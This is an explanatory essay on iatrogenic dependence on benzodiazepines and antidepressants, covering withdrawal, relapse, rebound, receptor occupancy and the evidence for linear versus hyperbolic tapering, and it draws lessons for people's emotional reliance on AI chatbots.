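# Lessons from iatrogenic medication dependence for reliance on emotionally supportive AI

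## What dependence, withdrawal and reliance mean

"Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment, and iatrogenic dependence is dependence on a medicine that a doctor prescribed in good faith. The best-known examples are benzodiazepines, such as diazepam (Valium), which treat anxiety and insomnia, and opioid painkillers, such as oxycodone. Antidepressants can also cause symptoms when people stop taking them, and some everyday remedies for heartburn and headache can bring back the symptom they treat. Most of the affected patients took their medicine as directed, and it helped many of them, but they had problems when they tried to stop.

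In the past few years many people have begun using AI systems for comfort, company or personal advice, and researchers now ask whether this, like taking some medications, could become hard to give up. Chatbots differ from drugs, so the comparison may well fail in places. To find those places, we need to be precise about what clinicians mean by dependence, because people commonly use the word for several quite different conditions.

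### One patient and one sleeping pill

Take an invented patient, Ruth, who slept badly after losing her job. Her doctor prescribed a short-acting benzodiazepine and she took one tablet every night for a year. One Sunday she stops. (She should have cut down in steps, or tapered. Stopping a benzodiazepine abruptly after long use can cause seizures.)

Tolerance is a weaker effect from the same dose after repeated use, and it can develop quickly. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* (Lerner and Klein, 2019) cites a study of people with insomnia in which the benzodiazepine alprazolam lost about 40% of its efficacy after seven days.

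Tolerance to benzodiazepines develops as the brain compensates for their effects. These drugs strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that reduces brain activity. With long use, the brain's GABA receptors become less sensitive, and the excitatory systems that GABA restrains recover their output. As long as Ruth takes the tablet, the drug and the compensation roughly cancel out. When she stops, the compensation remains, but the drug no longer offsets it. Withdrawal symptoms are therefore largely the opposite of the drug's effects, such as agitation after a calming drug or sleeplessness after a sleeping pill.

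Physical dependence is this adapted state. Ruth could not have noticed it while she kept taking the tablets. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, defines dependence in *Medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms* (2022) as tolerance together with withdrawal symptoms. NICE adds that dependence matters clinically only once someone needs to reduce or stop the medicine. After a year, Ruth is almost certainly dependent. *Supporting Patients Through Benzodiazepine Tapering*, a 2025 summary of American guidance, reports that nearly everyone who takes these drugs daily or almost daily for more than a month is physically dependent.

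Ruth is not addicted, though. She never took a second tablet or went to a second doctor for more, and she feels no craving. Addiction means compulsive use despite harm, with craving and loss of control, and it is rare among people on prescribed benzodiazepines. Brunner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, estimate that 1.5% of people who use benzodiazepines meet the criteria for a use disorder, the diagnosis that covers addiction. Addiction can also occur without physical dependence. Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman (2021), in *Drug dependence is not addiction—and it matters*, point out that people who give up cocaine typically have severe cravings but none of the vomiting and sweating of heroin withdrawal.

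Confusing the two has had consequences. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual called addiction "substance dependence" until 2013, and the international coding system still had similar wording when Szalavitz and colleagues wrote. They describe a review of records for 520 American veterans whose doctors had entered a code for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7% showed clear signs of an opioid use disorder. Nearly a fifth showed no sign of addiction and were taking opioids long-term for pain.

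On Monday and Tuesday nights Ruth hardly sleeps, and her insomnia is worse than anything she remembers from before the prescription. This is rebound, the temporary return of the original symptom in a stronger form. According to *Alliance for Sleep Clinical Practice Guideline on Switching or Deprescribing Hypnotic Medications* (Watson, Benca and colleagues, 2023), rebound usually starts one or two days after the last dose of a short-acting benzodiazepine, and two to seven days after the last dose of a long-acting one. It can last several days, often with extra anxiety. Ruth also feels shaky, and ordinary daylight hurts her eyes, which it never did before. Withdrawal is the general name for symptoms that come from reducing or stopping something to which a person has adapted. Some researchers, including Horowitz, Lamberson and colleagues (2026) in *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine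 and Z-drug dose reduction*, count rebound as one form of withdrawal.

Another possibility is that Ruth's insomnia never went away and the pill was holding it back all year. In that case she is having a relapse, a return of the original condition. Relapse is unrelated to dependence, but it tends to appear in the same weeks as withdrawal.

By Thursday Ruth has had enough. She takes a tablet, sleeps, and concludes that she cannot sleep without it. Watson and colleagues warn that rebound insomnia makes people anxious about the coming night and strengthens their belief that they need the drug. Ruth may be right, but she cannot tell from one bad week.

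### Telling withdrawal from relapse

Clinicians mainly look at how soon the symptoms began, whether any of them are new, and how quickly they go away when the patient restarts the drug. Much of the detailed research on these signs concerns antidepressants, and some of it does not apply well to sleeping pills.

Horowitz and Taylor (2022), in *Distinguishing relapse from antidepressant withdrawal*, expect withdrawal to start within days of a dose cut and relapse to start after weeks, months or years. Malhi and Bell (2022), in *A key clinical consideration*, offer a rule of thumb: withdrawal starts after one or two days, peaks at one or two weeks and clears within one or two months, whereas relapse comes on slowly and then stays. There are many exceptions. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) leaves the body so slowly that withdrawal may take weeks to appear, and some people get late symptoms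 even from short-lived drugs, for reasons that aren't well understood. Doctors used to treat any symptom that lasted beyond about three weeks as relapse. Horowitz and Taylor now consider this unsafe, because withdrawal lasts months or even years in some people.

Timing is hard to interpret in Ruth's case for a different reason. Depression tends to come in episodes, so one that begins three days after the last tablet may be withdrawal rather than a relapse. But chronic insomnia occurs most nights, so if the pill was still suppressing Ruth's, it could return on Monday, at the same time as the rebound.

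New symptoms are better evidence of withdrawal. Nausea, dizziness and electric-shock sensations in the head are not part of depression, and Horowitz and Taylor think the shocks are distinctive enough to settle the diagnosis by themselves. Malhi and Bell are wary of treating any symptom as conclusive. For benzodiazepines, *Benzodiazepines II*, a 2018 review, lists seizures, delirium, tingling and hypersensitivity to light or sound, and finds few other symptoms that can be distinguished from ordinary anxiety. So Ruth's sore eyes are some evidence of withdrawal, and her shakiness is much weaker evidence. She could be in withdrawal without any new symptoms, because the most common symptoms of withdrawal are psychological, as *Deprescription of Psychotropics in Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, notes. A new symptom can also be the start of an unrelated illness.

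NICE also suggests asking whether a familiar symptom feels different from before, or more intense. That is sensible, but it relies on memory. Ruth would have to compare this week's nights with nights from more than a year ago.

Antidepressants take weeks to lift a depression, so if low mood clears within days of restarting one, the drug has more likely ended a withdrawal reaction than treated a relapse. A sleeping pill, however, can work the first night whatever the cause of the sleeplessness, so Ruth's good sleep on Thursday is almost no evidence of what had been keeping her awake. A failure to improve is also hard to interpret. Restarting an antidepressant may help less if the patient has waited weeks, and Horowitz and colleagues report that long-lasting benzodiazepine withdrawal often does not respond to restarting at all.

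The signs distinguish withdrawal from relapse much better when considered together. Someone who becomes dizzy and tearful two days after a dose cut, has felt the same after forgetting a dose, and recovers soon after restarting is very probably in withdrawal. The course over several weeks also helps, since withdrawal after a small dose cut usually rises, peaks and fades, while relapse does not. For Ruth, a slow taper with a sleep diary would be far more informative than one abrupt stop. But Malhi and Bell think it possible, and perhaps common, for withdrawal and relapse to occur together, and Horowitz and Taylor allow that withdrawal might trigger a genuine relapse.

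A doctor who mistakes withdrawal for relapse may put the patient back on the drug for years, and the patient may come to believe that she has a severe, lasting illness.

### When needing something is not a harm

Suppose Ruth's doctor carefully tapers her dose and finds that the insomnia is real and the pill still helps. Ruth then needs the pill, but that need alone is not a harm, just as people with type 1 diabetes are not harmed merely by needing insulin every day for life. Szalavitz and colleagues make the same point about blood thinners and HIV drugs. NICE tells prescribers to explain, before the first dose of a benzodiazepine or opioid, that dependence is an expected effect and not in itself a reason to avoid the medicine.

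When does it become a problem? Szalavitz and colleagues answer that it does so when people carry on although the substance harms them or its risks outweigh its benefits, or when severe withdrawal makes it difficult to stop a medicine that no longer helps. That yields a test which applies to a pill and a chatbot alike:

- Does continued use still bring a benefit?
- Can the person stop without disproportionate distress?

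"Benefit" has to mean benefit minus harm. The harms of a benzodiazepine include falls and poorer memory, and those of an AI system might include fewer evenings with friends. Benefit also has to be measured against how the person would feel once any adaptation had faded, rather than how they feel on the first bad nights after stopping. Otherwise a pill that only holds off its own withdrawal will seem to work.

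"Disproportionate" means greater than the lost benefit can explain. Someone who stops wearing glasses sees as poorly as they did before, and a person with type 1 diabetes who stops insulin becomes gravely ill because of the diabetes. In both cases, the lost benefit explains the harm. But if Ruth's pill stopped helping months ago and she still has a run of nights worse than any she had before it when she stops taking it, her distress is out of proportion to what she is giving up.

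The two answers can differ. A man who works and sleeps well on an opioid, and would suffer badly without it, is dependent. His doctor should have warned him how hard stopping could be, but his reliance is not harmful as long as the benefit lasts. A woman who takes a useless pill and could drop it tomorrow has a pointless habit. Reliance is most clearly harmful when the benefit has gone and the person still cannot easily stop. This test is rough, and it leaves out the person's wish to stop, which NICE includes among its reasons for discussing withdrawal and which should be reason enough for an adult.

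### Who turns to AI for emotional support

Talking to an AI system puts no substance in the body, so physical dependence in the pharmacological sense does not apply. A closer medical term is psychological dependence, used by Lerner and Klein for a felt need for something, either for its good effects or to avoid the bad effects of going without it. Emotional dependence on AI is similarly a form of reliance in which a person feels distress without the AI, or keeps seeking it despite little benefit or some harm. Psychologists also separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can keep wanting something while liking it less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts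 of human-AI relationships*.

Before the trial began, the researchers surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample of British adults chosen to match the census. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, emotional support or socialising; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to have done this, and heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others. People who sign up for a month of conversations with a chatbot may be keener on AI than other adults, so the true shares could be somewhat lower, although growth in AI use since then would push them up.

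American figures are similar. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from 2025 in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which such exchanges made up roughly 3% of all conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. The two figures are compatible because many people seek emotional support from AI only occasionally and use the same assistant for everything else.

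Shi and colleagues argue that people commonly start getting emotional support from AI while using it for something else. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals how frightened she is. The reply is kind, and it is easier to ask the next time. Someone who starts this way has no first appointment like Ruth's, at which a doctor could have told her that stopping might be hard.

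## Benzodiazepine dependence at prescribed doses

A doctor in the 1960s or 1970s would probably not have warned Ruth either. Many prescribers then believed that benzodiazepines were harmless and carried no risk of dependence. Evidence of dependence appeared within a year of the first benzodiazepine's launch, but American regulators did not add it to the boxed warning, their most prominent kind, until almost sixty years later.

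### A safer replacement for barbiturates

Before 1960, doctors mostly treated anxiety and sleeplessness with barbiturates, which are dangerous in overdose. Guina and Merrill note in *Benzodiazepines I* (2018) that a barbiturate can kill at ten times the usual dose, whereas a benzodiazepine takes more than a hundred times. Meprobamate (Miltown), an earlier attempt at a gentler drug, went on sale in 1954 and sold very well, but patients became physically dependent on it too, and it proved little safer than barbiturates (Shade, Ritvo and colleagues, *Long-term neurological consequences following benzodiazepine exposure*, 2025).

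Chlordiazepoxide (Librium), the first benzodiazepine, reached the market in 1960. It was the most prescribed drug in the United States until diazepam, another benzodiazepine, overtook it. By the 1970s benzodiazepines were the most prescribed medicines in the world. Doctors prescribed them for anxiety and insomnia, but also for muscle tension, everyday stress, vague physical complaints and heart attacks.

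The first warning came almost at once, in 1961, when the American physician Leo Hollister and two colleagues described withdrawal reactions in patients who had abruptly stopped chlordiazepoxide after taking far more than the usual dose. In *Addiction of High Dose of Benzodiazepine*, Casari, Metastasio and colleagues (2022) date the first report of tolerance to the same year. They think that enthusiasm for the new drugs led people to overlook this report and the ones that followed.

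Officials began to act in the 1970s. In 1975 the United States put benzodiazepines on a list of restricted drugs. Guina and Merrill attribute the decision to worries about abuse, whereas Horowitz and colleagues connect it with reports of dependence at normal doses. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy led a Senate hearing on the dangers of the drugs. In 1980 Britain's Committee on the Review of Medicines examined dependence and withdrawal, and recommended that all patients stopping a benzodiazepine do so gradually.

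Much of the case that ordinary doses could cause dependence came from British researchers. The psychiatrist Malcolm Lader warned that even patients on low, therapeutic doses could become dependent, and another psychiatrist, Peter Tyrer, ran some of the early controlled studies of withdrawal. Heather Ashton, a pharmacologist, collected the experiences of hundreds of people who were trying to stop. In 1984 she described 12 patients who, after stopping, had all developed new symptoms such as tingling and distorted perception that lasted at least six months. Her 1987 study followed 50 people who had taken benzodiazepines for one to 22 years. Forty-six stopped, but about 30% of the group still had symptoms when she checked ten months to three and a half years later. People who seek specialist help are likely to be having the most trouble, so the share with lasting symptoms is probably lower among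 all patients who stop.

Several controlled trials in the 1980s confirmed that therapeutic doses could cause dependence. By 1988 British guidance recommended prescribing benzodiazepines for only two to four weeks, and the American Psychiatric Association recognised the risk in 1990. Oldenhof, Anderson-Wurf and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs*, judge that the 1988 advice had little effect on prescribing. Long-term use was already widespread, and no public health campaign warned patients about the risk. In the United States, use fell slowly after the mid-1980s as newer antidepressants replaced benzodiazepines in much of the treatment of anxiety. It rose again between 1999 and 2014, largely because of long-term prescriptions.

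In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated the boxed warning on benzodiazepines to cover abuse, addiction, physical dependence and withdrawal. The agency said that physical dependence can develop after several days to weeks of steady use, even when the drugs are taken as prescribed, and that the earlier prescribing information had not adequately warned of this.

Many patients are still prescribed benzodiazepines for much longer than the four-week limit. *Long-term use of benzodiazepines in chronic insomnia* (Soyka, Wild and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 survey of 602 doctors in five European countries, who estimated that their patients with insomnia took a benzodiazepine for 15 weeks on average. National averages ranged from 7 weeks in Britain to 23 in Spain. Idorsia, which makes a competing insomnia drug, commissioned the research, and the doctors may have misremembered.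 But prescription records in the same study gave similar results. Average courses ranged from 62 days for lorazepam in Germany to 230 days for alprazolam and oxazepam in France.

### Why recognition was slow

Shade and colleagues think doctors overlooked the early reports because benzodiazepines had so greatly reduced the risk of death by overdose. Doctors who had lost patients to barbiturates had good reason to welcome this, but a low risk of death doesn't show that patients will be able to stop taking a drug. Benzodiazepines are also much less safe when combined with other drugs. According to Brunner and colleagues, nearly 88% of American overdose deaths involving benzodiazepines in 2021 also involved opioids.

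Dependence on a prescribed benzodiazepine usually involves a low dose that the patient never increases, and Oldenhof and colleagues give this as one reason it so often goes unnoticed. Doctors expected to find dependence in people who misused drugs, raised their own doses or went from one doctor to another. A patient like Ruth, who collects the same prescription every month and feels fine, shows her doctor none of these signs. Doctors could easily discount even Hollister's report because his patients had taken such large doses.

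The biggest obstacle was probably that withdrawal from an anxiety drug looks like anxiety. Shade and colleagues write that research on lasting symptoms stalled for decades because doctors assumed any trouble after stopping was the original problem returning. Experience tends to reinforce this mistake, as it did when Ruth went back to her tablets and slept. Brunner and colleagues describe a related mistake. A person on a high dose may have been sleeping longer than someone her age needs to, so when the dose falls and her sleep returns to normal, she may think she has insomnia.

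Casari and colleagues observe that both doctors and patients often preferred years of one or two pills a day to a struggle with anxiety and sleeplessness. That preference is reasonable if the pill still works, but this is hard to know while the patient keeps taking it. Brunner and colleagues add that doctors often renew prescriptions without discussing tapering because they fear causing withdrawal, although many patients say they would consider it if their doctor brought it up.

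Controlled experiments avoided some of these difficulties. In a 1986 trial by Busto and colleagues, which Shade and colleagues summarise, 21 long-term users switched to an equivalent dose of diazepam and 19 switched to a placebo. Four weeks after stopping, the most common complaints in the placebo group included anxiety, insomnia, headache, tremor and disturbed sensation. Two people had ringing in the ears for eight months. The anxiety could have been the old illness, but the ringing is much harder to explain that way. Busto and colleagues later described a 49-year-old man whose incapacitating ringing stopped 15 minutes after he restarted diazepam, which he never managed to come off. The timing is striking, though one case proves little by itself.

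Flumazenil, a drug that blocks benzodiazepines at their receptor, allows a more direct test of whether symptoms come from withdrawal or a returning anxiety disorder. Horowitz and colleagues cite a controlled study from 1999 in which researchers gave flumazenil to people who had long taken low doses of benzodiazepines, and withdrawal symptoms began rapidly. An anxiety disorder would be unlikely to return just after an injection, so people on low doses had adapted to the drug, whatever other conditions they had.

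### How the brain adapts

A GABA-A receptor is a channel in the membrane of a nerve cell. When GABA attaches to it, the channel opens, chloride flows in and the cell becomes less likely to fire. A benzodiazepine attaches to a separate site on the receptor and makes the channel open more often in response to GABA.

Researchers are still unsure how the brain compensates for this. Findings are mixed on whether receptors become fewer or less sensitive, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Laboratory work suggests that a likely mechanism is "uncoupling", in which the drug still attaches to its site but strengthens GABA's effect less than before. Long-term use also increases the number of receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical.

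The changes in the brain can take far longer to reverse than the drug takes to leave the body. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the interval between dose cuts should depend on how long the brain needs to readjust, rather than on the drug's half-life, which is less than a day for most benzodiazepines. No one can measure that readjustment time in an individual patient, so they use symptoms as a guide. They suggest cutting the dose by about 10% as a trial, observing the patient for two to four weeks, and making the next cut only after at least a week without symptoms.

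### Why equal cuts do not have equal effects

Suppose a patient takes 40 mg of a drug and reduces it by 10 mg at a time. The cuts are equal in milligrams, but their effects on the brain are not, because the number of receptors is limited. At a high dose the drug already occupies most of them, so removing some of it frees only a few. At a low dose the same reduction frees many more. The usual formula for this is:

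occupancy = D / (D + D50)

D is the dose, and D50 is the dose at which the drug occupies half the receptors. The formula's graph is a hyperbola that rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

Suppose D50 is 10 mg. At 40 mg the drug occupies 40/(40 + 10), or 80%, of the receptors. At 30 mg it still occupies 75%, so the first cut of 10 mg lowers occupancy by only 5 percentage points. The last cut, from 10 mg to nothing, lowers it by 50 points. To lower occupancy by 20 points at each step instead, the doctor would cut the dose from 40 mg to 15, 6.7 and 2.5 mg, which give 60%, 40% and 20% occupancy, and then to zero.

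| Illustrative taper (D50 = 10 mg) | Doses (mg) | Occupancy (%) | Fall at each step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts in dose | 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 80, 75, 67, 50, 0 | 5, 8, 17, 50 |
| Equal falls in occupancy | 40, 15, 6.7, 2.5, 0 | 80, 60, 40, 20, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |

The first taper is linear and the second is hyperbolic. The hyperbolic taper begins with a cut from 40 mg to 15 mg, and no sensible doctor would do this in only four steps. A real taper would use many more, but the cuts would still be large at high doses and tiny at low doses.

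Horowitz and colleagues estimate that cutting diazepam from 50 mg to zero in steps of 12.5 mg lowers receptor occupancy by 6.6, 10.0, 16.7 and finally 33.6 percentage points. Lowering occupancy in four equal steps would require doses of 50, 24.9, 12.4, 5.0 and 0 mg. These estimates fit the same formula with a D50 of about 25 mg, so the estimated curve bends more gently than the illustrative one. The last 12.5 mg cut lowers occupancy five times as much as the first, rather than ten times.

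For someone on a lower dose the difference shrinks further. Take a patient on 10 mg of diazepam who cuts by 2.5 mg at a time. With a D50 of 25 mg, her occupancy falls by roughly 5, 6, 8 and 9 points, so the last step is less than twice the size of the first. The curve is nearly straight at the bottom, and a patient who starts there gains much less from a hyperbolic taper than one who starts at 50 mg. (She still gains from small steps, since stopping from 10 mg all at once would cost her nearly 30 points.)

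The occupancy curve agrees with some clinical experience. Ashton observed that patients taking 20 mg of diazepam could generally tolerate a 1 mg cut, but that those taking 5 mg did better with smaller cuts. On the published figures, a 1 mg cut from 5 mg lowers occupancy by a little over twice as much as the same cut from 20 mg.

But the curve comes from a 1991 brain-scanning study of baboons, whose doses Horowitz and colleagues converted to human equivalents. They acknowledge that the data describe single doses and averages across animals, so they may not apply to a particular patient who has taken a drug for ten years. They argue that the general shape follows from how drugs bind to receptors, and so should hold in people even if the exact numbers differ. I find no reason to doubt the shape, but how much it matters for a given patient depends on the exact numbers. The argument also relies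 on a link between receptor occupancy and how bad withdrawal feels. Horowitz and colleagues call a straight-line relationship plausible, but no one has measured it.

### What happened when patients tried to stop

Two small randomised trials, with 70 participants in total, compared stopping benzodiazepines abruptly with tapering over seven or eight days. Brunner and colleagues report that the two groups were equally likely to stop completely. But the people who tapered had less severe withdrawal and insomnia from the fourth day and for up to four weeks.

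Longer tapers in early trials were still fast by today's standards. Schweizer and colleagues (1990) cut the dose by a quarter of the original amount each week. About 90% of the patients had withdrawal symptoms, and 42% of those on short-acting drugs and 32% of those on long-acting drugs could not stop. A randomised trial by Oude Voshaar and colleagues (2003) compared usual care with tapering at the same pace, either alone or with group cognitive behavioural therapy. Nearly a quarter of participants dropped out, and 15 months later only 36% of those who had tapered over four weeks had successfully stopped. In the American Pharmacists Association's *Guideline details slow, personalized approach to benzodiazepine tapers*, Amy VandenBerg, who helped write the 2025 American guideline, notes that recommendations to cut by 25% every one or two weeks persist in practice despite limited evidence.

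Reviews disagree about how much tapering helps compared with usual care. Horowitz and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which gradual tapering multiplied the odds of stopping by about six. Zeraatkar, Kumbargere Nagraj and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, pooled five trials with 839 patients and found a smaller benefit. Tapering produced a statistically significant increase in the proportion of patients who stopped, but the increase fell below their threshold for clinical importance, and tapering may have worsened quality of life and physical functioning. They rated this evidence as low in certainty.

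The newer review is more thorough, but it cannot show that slow tapering fails, because hardly any of its trials tested slow tapering. One trial cut the dose by 25% a week and another by 25% every two weeks. The gentlest schedule described was a cut of 10–25% every two or three weeks. The finding that pace made no difference therefore comes from comparing fast tapers with slightly slower ones.

Educating patients did better in the same review. Across nine trials with 4,709 patients, education led to about 144 more people stopping per 1,000 than usual care did, with a plausible range from 61 to 246. This evidence was also of low certainty. A randomised trial published in 2014 tested the best-known programme, EMPOWER (Eliminating Medications Through Patient Ownership of End Results), which gave participants printed material to help them manage their own reduction. The trial showed that this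 approach could reduce long-term use, according to *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2026), which describes a second trial using an electronic version. Brunner and colleagues note that none of the 303 patients in the original trial had a major adverse event.

The educational booklets that outperformed tapering in these trials typically included a tapering schedule themselves, along with the drug's harms, other treatments for insomnia and stories from people who had stopped. They also gave people a reason to begin tapering, which many had never had from their doctor.

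I.M. Matters' *Self-guided sleep intervention reduced sedative use, improved quality rest* (2024) describes a Canadian trial in which researchers assigned 565 people aged 65 or over, all taking benzodiazepines for insomnia, to receive one of two mailed packages or neither. One package offered a flexible schedule and taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. The other had a fixed schedule, information on risks and advice about sleep. Zeraatkar and colleagues conclude that the flexible package may be preferable.

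In the one trial in their review that measured sleep, patient education probably made little or no difference to insomnia symptoms or total sleep time. If the pills had still been helping these patients sleep, those who stopped should have slept worse. However, the average includes many people who kept taking the drug, so it could hide worse sleep among some who stopped.

Results for cognitive behavioural therapy are mixed. An older analysis of seven studies, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, found that adding psychological support to a taper raised the odds of stopping by about 80%, and that the advantage lasted to follow-up. Zeraatkar and colleagues looked at 11 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy and found no compelling evidence that it helped people stop. The therapy may still make the process more bearable or help with the insomnia that led to the prescription, but a count of people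 who stopped would not capture either benefit.

### Hiding the dose

Expectation, as well as pharmacology, may make the end of a taper hard. A patient who knows she is down to her last quarter of a tablet may expect a terrible night, lie awake waiting for it, and have one. Hiding the dose from her during the taper removes some of that expectation.

*Masked Taper With Behavioral Intervention for Discontinuation of Benzodiazepine Receptor Agonists* (Fung, Alessi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a masked taper, in which patients did not know how much of the drug each night's dose contained. Benzodiazepine receptor agonists include benzodiazepines and the "Z-drugs", newer sleeping pills such as zolpidem that act at the same receptor. The trial enrolled 188 people aged 55 or over who took low doses for insomnia, the equivalent of less than 8 mg of diazepam, at least two nights a week for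 three months or more, according to *Masked Taper, Targeted CBT May Help Older Patients With Insomnia Discontinue Benzodiazepines* (Psychiatric News, 2024). One group followed a written tapering schedule and had standard cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. The other had the masked taper and a version of the therapy that also addressed placebo effects. People in the masked group guessed their dose every day, according to *Does the Perceived Dosage of BZRAs During Tapering Affect Sleep Quality* (Wong, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024).

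At the first assessment, 88.4% of the masked group had stopped, compared with 67.4% of the others. After six months, the figures were 73.4% and 58.6%, Psychiatric News reports. The 14.8-point gap was statistically significant but smaller than the 20 points the researchers had used to plan the trial.

This is good evidence that expectation plays a part, but it does not show how large a part, because the groups differed in their therapy as well as in the masking. The masked group also seems to have slept no better than the other. These patients had relatively favourable prospects, since they took low doses, could attend weekly therapy and were not at high risk of complicated withdrawal. At such doses the receptor curve is nearly straight, so there is less pharmacological reason for the last step to be much worse than the first, and fear could explain more of any difference between them. The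 same trial in people on 40 mg of diazepam might have quite different results.

Masking also has the drawback that patients give up control of the schedule, whereas guidelines increasingly recommend that they set it. Fung's participants agreed to this in advance, which makes it very different from a doctor secretly lowering a patient's dose.

### Linear or hyperbolic tapering

In June 2025, ten American medical and professional societies published the joint guideline by Brunner and colleagues. It recommends starting with dose cuts of 5–10% every two to four weeks, and usually going no faster than 25% every two weeks. For patients who develop withdrawal symptoms, doctors can use hyperbolic tapering, in which each cut is a percentage of the latest dose. Someone on 10 mg of diazepam would go to 9 mg, then 8.1, 7.2 and 6.5.

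A year later Horowitz and colleagues argued that guidelines should generally recommend hyperbolic tapering without waiting for trials to compare it with linear tapering. They reason that equal dose cuts produce larger and larger falls in receptor occupancy, so a patient may do well for months and then find the last steps unbearable. They want final doses of diazepam as low as 0.2–0.5 mg, which would occupy 1–2% of receptors. NICE already recommends cuts in proportion to the current dose for several kinds of medicine, including antidepressants.

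The two positions differ less than they seem to. Horowitz and colleagues describe the American guideline's preferred method as linear, but Brunner and colleagues also tell doctors to consider smaller or slower cuts as the taper goes on, because many patients find the end hardest. Both groups would slow down or pause when symptoms become severe, and neither would have approved of Schweizer's schedule.

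The main remaining dispute is whether everyone should start on a hyperbolic taper or only those who struggle with a simpler schedule. The argument for starting everyone on one is that nobody can reliably predict who will have severe withdrawal, and a patient who has been through it may be reluctant to try again. But many people manage without one, and very small doses are hard to prepare. A quarter of the smallest lorazepam tablet still occupies an estimated 5.3% of receptors, so to go lower patients may need liquids or specially made doses, which cost more and are easy to measure wrongly.

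They also disagree about raising the dose again after a reduction. Brunner and colleagues advise against it unless symptoms are intolerable, because it can undo the brain's readjustment. In *Benzodiazepine receptor agonist deprescribing principles for long-term use and dependence*, a panel convened by Brandt, Lamberson and colleagues (2026) was more willing to allow an increase to limit withdrawal.

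No randomised trial had compared linear with hyperbolic tapering when the paper by Horowitz and colleagues appeared in June 2026, and none seems to have come out since. The paper cites the poor results of Schweizer and of Oude Voshaar as signs that linear tapering fails many patients, but those tapers were very fast as well as linear. A hyperbolic taper over four weeks might have failed too, and a linear one over a year might have worked. A useful trial would give both groups the same starting doses and total time, and vary only the pattern of the cuts. Ideally it would also mask the doses, given what Fung and colleagues found.

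Expert agreement does not fill this gap. Brandt and colleagues' panel strongly endorsed hyperbolic cuts, but gave the supporting evidence the lowest grade on its scale. Its 35 participants came mainly from two non-profits that campaign about harm from benzodiazepines, and four of the paper's authors also co-wrote the paper by Horowitz and colleagues. Horowitz and another co-author, David Taylor, wrote the *Maudsley Deprescribing Guidelines*, a handbook of hyperbolic schedules that their paper recommends. The two papers should therefore count as roughly one opinion. That opinion could still be right, since people who have spent years helping patients through withdrawal may well have noticed things that trials missed.

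Tapering can also take years. The panel of Brandt and colleagues suggests cutting by no more than 10% of the latest dose each month, and says that some people may need to reach 1% of their original dose before they stop. At exactly 10% a month, that takes 44 cuts, or more than three and a half years, though the panel would let patients go faster if they tolerate it. An older patient would still be exposed to the drug's risks for much of that time, although these should lessen as the dose drops. Equal cuts of 10% of the original dose every four weeks would instead take 40 weeks.

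Stopping may carry risks as well. In their guideline, Brunner and colleagues discuss a study of insurance records for 353,576 American patients, in which those who stopped benzodiazepines over a six-month period were 1.6 times as likely to die as those who continued. The study did not establish why people had stopped or how quickly. Doctors often withdraw these drugs from patients whose health is failing, which could account for much or all of the difference, and Brunner and colleagues did not think this finding outweighed the evidence of harm from continued use. They nevertheless tell doctors not to assume that tapering is right for everyone. For some patients, the best result is a partial taper to a lower dose whose benefits outweigh its risks.

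## Antidepressant withdrawal mistaken for relapse

Doctors often mistook antidepressant withdrawal for a return of the illness, as they did with benzodiazepines. With antidepressants, the mistake may also have affected the clinical trials that doctors rely on when they advise patients to keep taking the drugs. If so, some of the evidence that long-term treatment prevents depression shows only that people feel ill when they stop the drugs quickly.

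Almost a fifth of people in Britain and the United States use an antidepressant each year, according to *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues, 2025). Half of British users have taken one for more than a year, and almost half of American users for more than five years. *Internet and Telephone Support for Discontinuing Long-Term Antidepressants* (Kendrick, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which 30–50% of long-term users had no evidence-based reason to continue.

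### From "discontinuation syndrome" to withdrawal

Most people who take an antidepressant today take an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor), such as fluoxetine or sertraline. Fluoxetine went on sale in the United States at the end of 1987, and within a few years doctors were describing dizziness, nausea and irritability in patients who stopped SSRIs. According to the Chinese article *停用这种常见药，比戒海洛因还难？* (虎嗅网, 2026), expert panels funded by the antidepressant makers Eli Lilly and Wyeth chose in 1997 and 2006 to call these symptoms "discontinuation syndrome" rather than withdrawal, so that patients would not worry about addiction.

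Choosing a name that did not suggest addiction was reasonable, since antidepressants do not cause craving, and some researchers still prefer "discontinuation symptoms" as a plain description. The official advice on how long the symptoms last probably did more harm than the name. In 2009 NICE told British doctors that the symptoms were usually mild and cleared up in about a week, though they could be severe, particularly after an abrupt stop. A doctor who believed this would naturally diagnose a relapse in a patient who was still anxious and tearful after a month.

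Patients were among the first to object. On websites such as Surviving Antidepressants, they compared symptoms and worked out their own tapers, often with doses far smaller than any tablet. Two campaigners, Marion Brown and Stevie Lewis, petitioned the Scottish and Welsh parliaments. With Anne Guy and Mark Horowitz, they later analysed 158 accounts that people had sent in support of the petitions, and found many in which a doctor had diagnosed a relapse or a new illness instead of withdrawal. These accounts were good evidence that severe withdrawal existed, which official advice had given little weight. They can't show how common it is, because people who stop without trouble have little reason to write to a parliament.

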